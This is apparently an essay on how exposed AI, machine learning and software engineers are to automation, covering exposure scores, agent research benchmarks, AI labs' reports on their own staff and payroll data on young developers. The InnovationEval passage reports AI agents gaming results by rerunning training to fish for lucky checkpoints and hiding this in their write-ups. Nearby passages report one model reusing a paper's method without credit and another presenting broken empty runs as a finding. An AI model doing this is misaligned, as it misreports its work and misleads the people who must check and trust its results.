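- E1: the model can do this alone, through an ordinary chat window.
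- E2: the model can do this only with extra software, such as a program that finds the right documents for it.
- E0: the model can't do this even with extra software.

Their preferred score for an occupation is:

exposure = share of tasks rated E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks rated E2

E2 tasks get half weight because someone first has to build and install the extra software. The researchers also published a lower measure that counts only E1 tasks and a higher one that counts E2 tasks in full. Tasks that O*NET marks as core to an occupation count twice as much as the others.

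Both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the tasks. Their ratings matched about 66% of the time.

Computer programmers score 95% on this measure, according to *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026). The wider group of computing and mathematical occupations also includes software developers, data scientists and computer research scientists. Its average score is 74% in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) and 94% in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), a study by the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory. The 74% average counts every occupation equally, while the 94% average gives more weight to occupations with more workers, which may explain much of the difference.

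Software developers make up roughly a third of the workers in this group. If the weighted average is 94%, they must score at least about 80%, even if everyone else scores 100%. There are too few data scientists and research scientists to infer much about their scores from the average. Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations that depend on programming tend to score higher and those that depend on science and critical thinking lower, so research scientists may score below programmers. But mathematicians, who also do research, score 100%.

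These ratings date from early 2023. The raters' instructions described a model that could take in at most 2,000 words and knew nothing about recent events, and the raters had no experience of today's AI agents.

*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yin and colleagues that gave the 2023 rating instructions to three newer models. The models' average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. They disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work, so their ratings of programming may be more consistent.

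Some newer ratings are lower, even though AI has improved. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) regraded 3,684 tasks from exposed to not exposed, including flight attendants announcing delays. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence* had three models grade tasks using evidence about what AI can do, and programmers' scores fell from 95% to between 78% and 89%. Programming is still among the most exposed occupations.

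### Scores based on abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans developed a different method, which starts with the abilities a job requires. It uses ten AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, and 52 human abilities from O*NET, such as written comprehension and finger dexterity. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rate how closely each AI application relates to each ability.
2. Add up the ten ratings for each ability to get its exposure.
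3. Average the exposure of the abilities an occupation uses, giving more weight to those that are more important and that it needs at a higher level.
4. Rescale the results so that all occupations fall between 0 and 1.

Suppose a job uses only two abilities. Written comprehension has an exposure of 8 and a weight of 3, and finger dexterity has an exposure of 2 and a weight of 1. The job's raw score is (8 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ 4, or 6.5.

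The original ratings reflect AI as it was in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT. PwC updated them for its 2026 report by having its own specialists rate AI applications again. Lawyers got a raw score of 6.85, which became 0.974 after rescaling. That puts them among the most exposed occupations, but it doesn't mean that AI could do 97% of their work.

PwC also puts software developers in the exposed part of its chart. Machine learning engineers would almost certainly fall there too, because both jobs depend on reasoning, mathematics and reading technical material. A method based only on abilities would give the two jobs nearly the same score.

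### Scores based on use

Massenkoff and McCrory measured what people do with AI. Their "observed exposure" uses records of how people used Anthropic's Claude models in August and November 2025, matched to O*NET's tasks. A task scores zero if Claude rarely did it at work or if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it E0. Otherwise its score is:

task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share

The automated share is the proportion of uses in which Claude did the task itself instead of working on it with a person. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight on those that take more time.

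Suppose a job has ten equally long tasks. People often use Claude for six of them, and half of the use for each task is automated. Each of the six scores 0.75, so the job scores 45%. That is lower than the 60% of tasks for which people often use Claude, and it doesn't measure the share of the work that Claude does.

Programmers had the highest exposure score, at 75%, while the computing and mathematical group averaged 33%. The top ten listed by the website AI Productivity also includes software testers (52%), information security analysts (49%) and, in tenth place, computer support specialists (47%). Software developers, data scientists and computer research scientists are not on the list, so each must have scored about 47% or less.

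The gap between programmers and developers probably comes from how the government defines the two jobs. Programmers mostly write and test code, while developers also design the software and work out what its users need. TechInformed, a technology news site, notes that official projections for the decade from 2024 show programmers' jobs falling by 6% and developers' jobs growing by 15.8%. Exposure therefore seems to depend a lot on an engineer's mix of duties, and a software engineer who mostly designs systems may be less exposed than an AI engineer who mostly writes code.

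Programmers lead partly because the score reflects who uses Claude, which is especially popular for coding. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) built ten versions of the score from different sources, including Microsoft's Copilot and the service businesses use to connect their own software to Claude. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) also points out that observed exposure isn't independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI, because it is partly based on the 2023 ratings.

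The records are also more than a year old, and coding agents have improved a lot since then. Even so, observed exposure is the most recent of the three main scores, and the only one that reflects what people use AI for.

Observed exposure is weakly linked to official job projections. For every extra 10 percentage points of exposure, projected growth over the decade is 0.6 points lower. At that rate, the 42-point gap between programmers and the average for their group would correspond to only 2.5 points less projected growth. The 2023 scores alone have no such link.

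### Ten tasks for each job

The example below applies the 2023 rating rules to ten invented tasks each for a machine learning engineer and a web developer.

| Machine learning engineer | Rating | Web developer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code to clean the training data | E1 | Write the code for a page's layout | E1 |
| Write the code that trains the model | E1 | Write the code behind an order form | E1 |
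| Write tests for the code | E1 | Write tests for the code | E1 |
| Write instructions for colleagues | E1 | Write instructions for colleagues | E1 |
| Compare models on data they haven't seen | E2 | Rewrite old code in a newer language | E1 |
| Try different training settings | E2 | Turn a designer's image into a working page | E2 |
| Set up the servers that run the model | E2 | Check the site in several browsers | E2 |
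| Find out why accuracy has fallen | E2 | Find out why a page loads slowly | E2 |
| Agree with managers how many errors are acceptable | E0 | Agree with the client what the site should do | E0 |
| Decide whether to release the new model | E0 | Watch people use the site and decide what to change | E0 |

The machine learning engineer has four E1 tasks and four E2 tasks, for a score of 60%. The web developer has five E1 tasks and three E2 tasks, for a score of 65%. Changing the rating of one web development task from E1 to E2 would remove the gap. People and GPT-4 disagreed on about a third of tasks, so two raters would probably disagree on three or four tasks in each list.

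The choice of core tasks matters more. If only the last two tasks in each list are core, the scores fall to 50% and 54%.

The gap also disappears if E2 tasks count in full, which makes both scores 80%. Counting them in full may now be the better measure for software jobs, because a coding agent is the kind of extra software that E2 tasks need. Machine learning engineers would then have no advantage, unless agents are much worse at machine learning than at web development.

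Two jobs with the same score can also have different prospects. A job with ten E2 tasks and a job with five E1 tasks and five E0 tasks both score 50%, but a worker in the second job can spend the time saved on the five tasks that AI can't do. Hampole and colleagues, cited by Massenkoff and McCrory, argue that higher average exposure lowers demand for workers, but that demand holds up better when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. Neither engineer in the example has this advantage over the other, because both have two E0 tasks.

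### Why AI titles have no score of their own

AI engineers and machine learning engineers have no occupation code of their own, so they get the exposure score of whichever code they are classified under, such as software developers or data scientists. Two people with the same title and duties can therefore have different scores.

The data scientist code fits machine learning engineers poorly. Only three of the 16 tasks on O*NET's list are clearly about building models, and only one is about writing programs. Others include designing surveys, which few machine learning engineers do. The list has no task for putting a model into a product or keeping it running.

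Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared seven sets of exposure scores, found that they disagreed considerably, and averaged five of them to get a more reliable set. Averaging can reduce the errors in individual scores, but not any error that comes from rating whole occupations, which all of these scores do.

A more useful score would rate the duties in job adverts for each title, as Chen and colleagues did when they matched Chinese adverts to a list of standard tasks. Even that score would be hard to interpret. *A Real-Time Look at How AI Is Reshaping Work*, from ISI, a research institute at the University of Southern California, reports that software engineers and data scientists had the highest exposure on its measure because their jobs involve building or deploying AI systems. AI engineers would score very high on a measure like that because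 they make AI, so their score would be a poor guide to whether AI could replace them.

### Whether AI takes the expert tasks or the routine ones

AI's effect on pay and employment also depends on which tasks it takes over. When it takes over routine tasks, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it, so pay tends to rise. Pay tends to fall when AI takes over expert tasks, because more people can then do the job, although the number of jobs may grow.

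Computers have had opposite effects on jobs that lost routine tasks to them. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two such jobs, accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their employment rose by 175%. An exposure score that counted automated tasks could have rated the two jobs the same.

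Klein Teeselink and Carey studied AI's effect on jobs and pay using hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries, from before and after the release of ChatGPT. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) summarises their results. Postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations where AI could automate many tasks. Pay in these occupations rose where AI could do the less skilled tasks, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, and fell where it could do the specialised ones. The researchers give junior software engineers as an example of workers whose pay is at risk of falling.

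PwC used their data to sort jobs into three groups: 22% of advertised jobs are coming to need more expertise, 52% are coming to need less, and 26% have little exposure to AI. PwC puts software developers in the group whose need for expertise is falling, along with loan officers and finance managers.

Pay and job postings have grown faster in the more expert group. Its advertised pay rose by 37% between 2021 and 2025, compared with 26% for jobs that need less expertise. PwC correctly describes this as 42% faster growth, though that sounds like more than a gap of 11 percentage points. Postings rose by 39% from 2018 to 2025 in the more expert group and by 17% in the other.

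AI can't explain all of this. Both comparisons begin before ChatGPT came out, although PwC says the pay gap has grown since 2022. The more expert group also includes nursing aides and air traffic controllers, whose pay depends on things that have little to do with AI. The figures are averages for very large groups, so they don't show that software developers' pay rose by only 26%.

The classification also depends on what counts as expertise in software engineering. PwC has put developers in the right group if the hard part of the job is writing correct code, because AI is then taking over the expert tasks. If the hard part is deciding what to build and noticing when a program that seems to work is wrong, AI is taking over the routine tasks and developers should become more expert. PwC's classification probably fits junior engineers better than senior ones, because junior engineers spend more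 of their time writing code to someone else's design.

Compared with software engineers, machine learning engineers may have more knowledge that AI can't easily replace, such as how to tell whether a model's good results come from a flaw in the test data. But AI can also write training code and explain statistical methods, and needing those skills used to keep many software engineers out of the job. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) describes the effect of AI on pay as a race between productivity and scarcity. Workers who produce more are worth more to employers, but they lose bargaining power if many more people can do the job. The pay premium for AI engineers could therefore shrink even while demand for their work grows.

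MIT economist David Autor (2024) argues that AI could let more people with basic training do work now reserved for experts such as software engineers. He sees this wider access as an opportunity. It would be better for people trying to enter the field than for those already in it.

### Whether cheaper software means more work

The main argument against a pessimistic reading of these scores is that cheaper software could increase demand for the people who direct its development. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that using coal more efficiently could increase total consumption by making coal-powered work cheaper. Demand for engineers' time could rise in the same way if companies want much more software when it costs less.

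Suppose a company builds 10 features a year and each takes engineers 100 hours, for 1,000 hours of work. If AI halves the time per feature, the company has to build 20 features to need the same 1,000 hours. If it builds 25, it needs 1,250 hours, which is more work for engineers than before. If it builds only 15, it needs 750 hours and may cut jobs.

As AI takes over more of the work, a company has to build many more features to keep its engineers busy. If each feature needs only 10 hours of an engineer's time, the company has to build ten times as many, and at 5 hours, twenty times as many. Demand for software may well double when the price halves, but it is much less certain to grow twentyfold, so the argument is stronger for the AI of a few years ago than for agents that can build whole features.

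Steele and Cruz show that how easily AI can replace people also matters. In their model, a company uses 10 units of technology and 10 units of human work to produce 10 reports, and then AI doubles what the technology can do. If the company can't easily replace people with technology, output rises to 13.3, because human work now limits production. If it can, output rises to 14.8 with the same staff, and the company has much more reason to cut jobs. Cheaper production creates jobs when customers buy much more as prices fall and people remain hard to replace.

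In Anthropic's first study of how people used Claude, published in 2025, 57% of use involved working with a person and 43% involved doing the task for them. Steele and Cruz found that among jobs that use Claude heavily, those that use it to assist people pay slightly more than those that use it to replace human work. But these patterns come from 2025, and workers may hand over more tasks as agents become more reliable.

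PwC reports that headcount grew twice as fast at the companies most exposed to AI as at the least exposed. This is weak evidence for the argument because the growth is measured from 2018 and so includes the hiring boom before ChatGPT. PwC included only companies with figures for 2018 and for either 2024 or 2025, which leaves out any that closed in between. The recent rebound in US software job postings also fits the argument, but it could be a recovery from earlier cuts.

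PwC uses spreadsheets as an example of how one tool can help one job and harm another. Spreadsheets took over much of the skilled work of bookkeepers, whose numbers slowly declined, but they let financial analysts do more complex analysis, and the number of analysts grew. Coding agents could similarly reduce jobs for people who write code to a specification and increase jobs for people who decide what to build and check the result. Both AI engineers and software engineers do both kinds of work, so an AI engineer who mainly connects models to other programs by following a written design would then be more at risk than a software engineer who runs a large project with agents.

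## How much machine learning work AI agents can do

AI agents can now do most of the programming in machine learning work. On well-defined problems, the best agents can also choose experiments more efficiently than human experts. They are much worse at open-ended research, where it isn't clear in advance what a good answer would look like. This weakness protects some researchers and senior engineers from automation, but most people with an AI title do little open-ended research.

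The evidence comes from tests that gave agents real tasks and from AI companies' reports about their own staff. Both are more direct evidence than exposure scores, but most of the tests cover only a few tasks.

### The parts of the work

Official task lists are too vague to show which parts of machine learning work an agent could do. For example, one of O*NET's tasks for computer and information research scientists is to develop "solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost any computing work.

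*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks done at a frontier lab. It groups them into six stages: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rates how far AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI needs little or no human involvement). At level 4, AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch AI describes the ratings as quite subjective.

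Most machine learning engineers don't work at frontier labs, and a shorter list covers a typical job:

| Part of the work | Ordinary programming? | Is there a score an agent can optimise? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Mostly | Partly: better data should make the model more accurate, but finding out takes a training run |
| Writing training code | Yes | Yes: whether the tests pass and how fast the code runs |
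| Running and tuning experiments | Partly | Yes: the model's accuracy on data it hasn't seen |
| Deployment (putting the model into a product) | Yes | Yes: response time, cost and number of errors |
| Evaluation | Partly | Rarely, because someone first has to choose the score and decide whether to trust it |
| Choosing the question | No | No |

Data preparation, training code and deployment are mostly ordinary programming, so an agent that can do a software engineer's coding can do most of this work too.

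Work with a numerical score is easier to automate because an agent can use trial and error, keeping each change that improves the score. Andrej Karpathy's project *Autoresearch* used agents to improve the training of a small language model this way. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the agents found real improvements, but these were adjustments such as new values for constants in the training method. Karpathy found the agents "cagey" on open-ended ideas.

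Evaluation is harder to automate because a bad model can get a good score. If 1% of a bank's card payments are fraudulent, a model that never flags a payment is 99% accurate but catches no fraud. An agent told to maximise accuracy could easily produce a similar model, so someone has to realise that the bank should measure how much fraud the model catches and how many honest customers it blocks.

AI engineers mostly build on models that someone else trained, so they skip much of this list. They still have to decide what their product should do and whether its answers are good enough.

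### Ordinary software

If agents can do ordinary programming, they can do much of machine learning engineering, and in 2026 they worked on some very large programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust. Claude, supervised by one engineer, converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could read closely.

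*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

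Rewriting suits agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do, so an agent can find and fix differences in behavior without asking anyone. With a new product, someone has to decide what it should do. These two projects are therefore strong evidence that agents can write and correct code on a large scale, but weak evidence that they can do the rest of an engineer's job.

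Smaller tests lead to much the same conclusion. In SWE-bench, models have to fix real bugs in existing software, and Claude Mythos Preview fixed 93.9% of them, according to *Automating AI Research* (2026) in Import AI, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. The article describes the test as effectively solved, since some of the remaining tasks may be faulty.

AI engineers' work is close enough to ordinary software engineering that some people already think agents can do it. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and tried it on every practical task its writers could think of. They concluded that it belonged to a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". This was one team's impression, based on tasks they chose themselves, though AI engineers should know what their job involves.

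### Designing experiments

Early tests of AI agents on machine learning work are now useful only as history because models have improved so much since. The tests seemed to support the argument that agents can write the code but a specialist is needed to know which experiment to run. In MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, agents entered 75 past machine learning competitions, and the best agent did well enough for a medal in about 17% of them. In PaperBench, released in 2025, agents tried to reproduce 20 research papers from scratch, and the best scored 21%.

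*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested experiment design separately from coding. It gave 20 AI models eight open-ended problems like those that frontier labs work on. Each model proposed an experiment, a coding agent wrote and ran the code, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Every model worked with the same coding agent, so none could do better just by being a better programmer. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

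The main measure was a multiplier, the computing an expert needed to reach a result divided by the computing a model needed to match it. If the expert needed 23 hours of computing and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2.3. The study recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first, with an average multiplier of 2.3 at about a thirtieth of the cost of a typical expert attempt. Because there were only eight problems, its true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

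How fast the best models are improving depends on the measure. Their multiplier, which reflects how quickly they reach a good result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

Even so, TasteVal weakens the argument that choosing experiments will protect machine learning engineers from automation. Specialists spend much of their time choosing the next experiment and interpreting the last one, and the best model did both with less than half the computing.

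*TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research judgement, separates tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting results) from strategic taste (choosing a good problem and noticing when an odd result deserves a closer look). TasteVal is evidence only about tactical taste. Sherburn supplied the problems, so TasteVal didn't test whether models could find one worth solving.

### Inventing a method

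Epoch AI's InnovationEval was a harder test because the agent had to do everything from coming up with the idea to proving that it worked. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each agent had to invent a better way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither agent had seen, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

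On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and the figure falls to 15% after accounting for that. The gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs. Training involves chance, so some runs score higher than others even when nothing has changed. If chance typically moves the score by about one point, an agent that runs a useless method 20 times and reports only the best run will usually make it seem nearly two points better than it is. Fable 5 described its repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its repeats in its write-up.

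Epoch AI's staff therefore had to check each result, which is skilled work. Someone without a good grasp of statistics might have believed the write-ups.

Epoch AI also tested newer models whose training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several experiments went badly. None of the models matched the paper's results, so a lack of original ideas can't be the only reason they fell short.

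However, InnovationEval compares agents' work with one successful paper, and most human researchers probably couldn't invent something as good under the same conditions either. It is good evidence that agents can't yet replace a strong research team, but it doesn't show that they are worse than an ordinary machine learning engineer.

### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers.

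The agents did all the engineering without help, but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both papers.

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' records to find out why. Their essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, describes several failures of judgement. The agents proposed research directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When an AI reviewer pointed out problems, many of which the human reviewers later raised too, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing results. They also stopped with hours left and more than half of their AI model budget unspent.

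Some of these failures look easier to fix than others. Better instructions or software around the model might get an agent to use its whole budget. It is less clear how to stop an agent from abandoning a good idea too soon, and the researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their early conclusions.

The study also has limits. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of their own team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, so they recruited co-authors who disagreed.

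### Everyday professional work

Epoch AI has also tested whether agents could do its own staff's work, which includes coding, analysing data, planning research and designing charts. Many data scientists' jobs are closer to this work than to academic research.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI sets for its own employees. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then reported the empty runs as an important finding about the models.

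A human engineer can make the same mistake, but experienced engineers usually suspect the setup first when a fifth of their runs return nothing, and employers pay them in large part for that habit.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met the standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor's analysis of a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

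A score of 82% doesn't mean AI can do 82% of the job, because the missing requirements may be the hardest ones. A company also gains little from a report that someone has to check line by line and partly rewrite. But automation can happen one task at a time. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

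### What the labs report about themselves

AI companies have the best access to agents and the most reason to use them, so their staff's work offers an early look at how machine learning work may change. The companies also sell the agents, so the measurements behind their claims are worth checking.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the most detailed account. It announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research department were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked. This figure counts running time, so eight hours spent on a failed attempt add as much as eight hours spent solving a problem.

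The typical OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day, at the prices customers pay. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000, which exceeds the median US software developer's pay. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that this use was still growing very quickly.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of tasks. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. Several teams that held help sessions for researchers saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the output, but this probably understates how much agents contribute to planning, because OpenAI measured output by length and a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it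 out.

Over the previous six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

By November, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to a second OpenAI report covered in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which sound like a specialist's job, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). Inference code has to be extremely fast and work across many chips at once, so writing it is closer to advanced software engineering than to machine learning. At least at OpenAI, then, software engineers do some of the work that is best protected from automation.

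Anthropic let METR, an independent group that tests AI models, examine its research for 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the estimate includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

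Google DeepMind was more cautious in October, reporting no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

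The 88% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it counts a change that took an engineer one sentence of guidance the same as one that took a day. If AI cuts the human part of most changes from a day to an hour, nearly every change will still involve a person, but a much smaller team could handle them all. Import AI reports that the vast majority of the people its author meets at frontier labs now write code entirely through AI. They still have jobs, but those jobs no longer require them to write code themselves.

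### Why machine learning might be automated sooner

AI companies have a strong reason to automate machine learning first, because better AI research improves their products in every field. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that everyone serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate this work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the labs succeed, people whose work resembles AI research will be affected early.

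Much of that work is also software. The Hyperdimensional essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that a great deal of AI research is software engineering, such as speeding up complex systems and building interfaces to models. If so, progress on coding agents will carry over to machine learning almost automatically. Before today's agents existed, researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering tasks would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

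Feedback is often faster in machine learning than in other software work. A web developer may wait weeks to learn whether customers like a new page, while a small training run can produce a score in an hour. An agent can use such scores to correct itself many times a day, and labs can use tasks with clear scores to train better agents. In its September review of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The results can be compared without relying on taste.

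### What slows it down

Computing costs limit how much agents can work by trial and error. OpenRSI, a project that tests agents on building AI models, lists one initial training run that takes 18,432 H100 GPU-hours, about 460 times TasteVal's limit for a whole attempt. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost nearly $37,000.

But high computing costs protect engineers only if they choose experiments better than the agent. If the agent needs less than half the computing to reach the same result, as in TasteVal, expensive computing is a reason to use the agent. Most companies also train much smaller models. A bank could probably retrain its fraud model dozens of times for the price of an engineer's working day, so computing costs offer little protection there.

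AI models' poor judgement is a better reason to expect people to stay involved. Anthropic built a test called TASTE, in which models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers supplied the answers, and the test uses 92 pairs on which they tended to agree. Anthropic estimated that another researcher would give the same answer 77% of the time. Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, Fable 5 could have been little better than guessing.

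Researchers disagreed with the answers nearly a quarter of the time, so human judgement isn't perfect either. But the gap is large, and choosing a bad project can waste months of work and computing.

The work that agents can't do also limits how much they speed up the rest. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows by how much. If agents make a share p of the work s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by

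speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If agents do 80% of a project's work 100 times faster, the project finishes about 4.8 times faster, because the other 20% takes as long as before. If they speed up only half the work by that much, the project finishes about twice as fast. Kirgis and colleagues use this argument to question forecasts of explosive AI progress.

The same formula is less comforting for workers. In the first example, each project takes about a fifth as much of the engineers' time as before, so the company needs about five times as many projects to keep the whole team busy.

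These limits may not last. METR's review of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these abilities are becoming harder to measure, so a test that shows an agent's limits may soon be out of date.

### Whether the title offers any protection

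Agents are weakest at choosing the problem, defining success, noticing a false result and deciding when to change course. Someone has to do these things on any large project. A senior software engineer, for example, decides whether a company should rebuild or repair its payment system, what failure rate is acceptable and whether a passing test checks the right thing. Agents would struggle with those decisions for much the same reasons they struggled with the two conference papers.

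Most AI-titled jobs involve less research than the research tests might suggest. Only 4% of the people in Pave's AI and machine learning job family were research staff, and the others mostly build, adapt and run models. For example, an engineer who retrains a bank's fraud model each month mostly works with code and performance metrics. An agent could already do most of that job if someone had chosen sensible metrics.

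Machine learning engineers usually have the advantage of knowing more statistics. This matters more when agents produce dozens of results a day and describe them too favourably, because some of the apparent improvements will be due to chance. But a software engineer can gain the same advantage by learning statistics, without changing title, and an AI engineer who has never trained a model may lack it.

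Software engineers have a similar advantage. Someone who knows how a hospital's booking system fails on a busy Monday, or why an old piece of code must not change, can catch mistakes that an agent and a machine learning specialist would both miss. This knowledge takes years to build, so junior engineers with either title have little of it.

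## Layoffs and missing junior jobs

In the United States, employment of software developers in their early twenties has fallen sharply since late 2022, while employment of older developers has grown. The decline seems to be mainly due to companies hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Economists still disagree about how much of the decline AI caused.

No study seems to compare job losses between people with AI titles and ordinary software engineers. Indirect evidence suggests experience protects people much more than an AI title does.

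### Dismissals and hires that never happen

Displacement, the loss of work to automation, can happen in two ways. A company can dismiss people whose work AI now does, or it can stop replacing people who leave. Suppose a company has 100 engineers and 15 leave every year. If it hires only 5 replacements, it ends the year with 90 engineers, the same number as if it had replaced all 15 and dismissed 10 others.

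If a company laid off staff and also hired fewer graduates, only the layoffs would make the news. Layoff announcements usually include the number of jobs cut and a reason, but not the number of graduates the company would otherwise have hired. The company also chooses which reason to give, and investors may prefer to hear about AI rather than weak sales.

Payroll records list everyone a company pays each month, so researchers can count the people who join and leave but often can't tell whether someone resigned or lost their job. People resign less when jobs are scarce, so departures can fall even while dismissals rise.

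### Young developers in payroll data

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a US payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of companies from January 2021 to June 2026. It divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings from Eloundou et al. (2023).

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

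The clearest figure for software comes from the previous edition of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), which found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak by September 2025. The July 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* still showed large declines for that age group, modest declines for slightly older developers, and growth for the rest.

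Reduced hiring explains the gap better than increased departures. Since 2022, the share of young workers leaving their employer has fallen at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The share of new hires has also fallen, but more in the exposed occupations. This doesn't rule out more layoffs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

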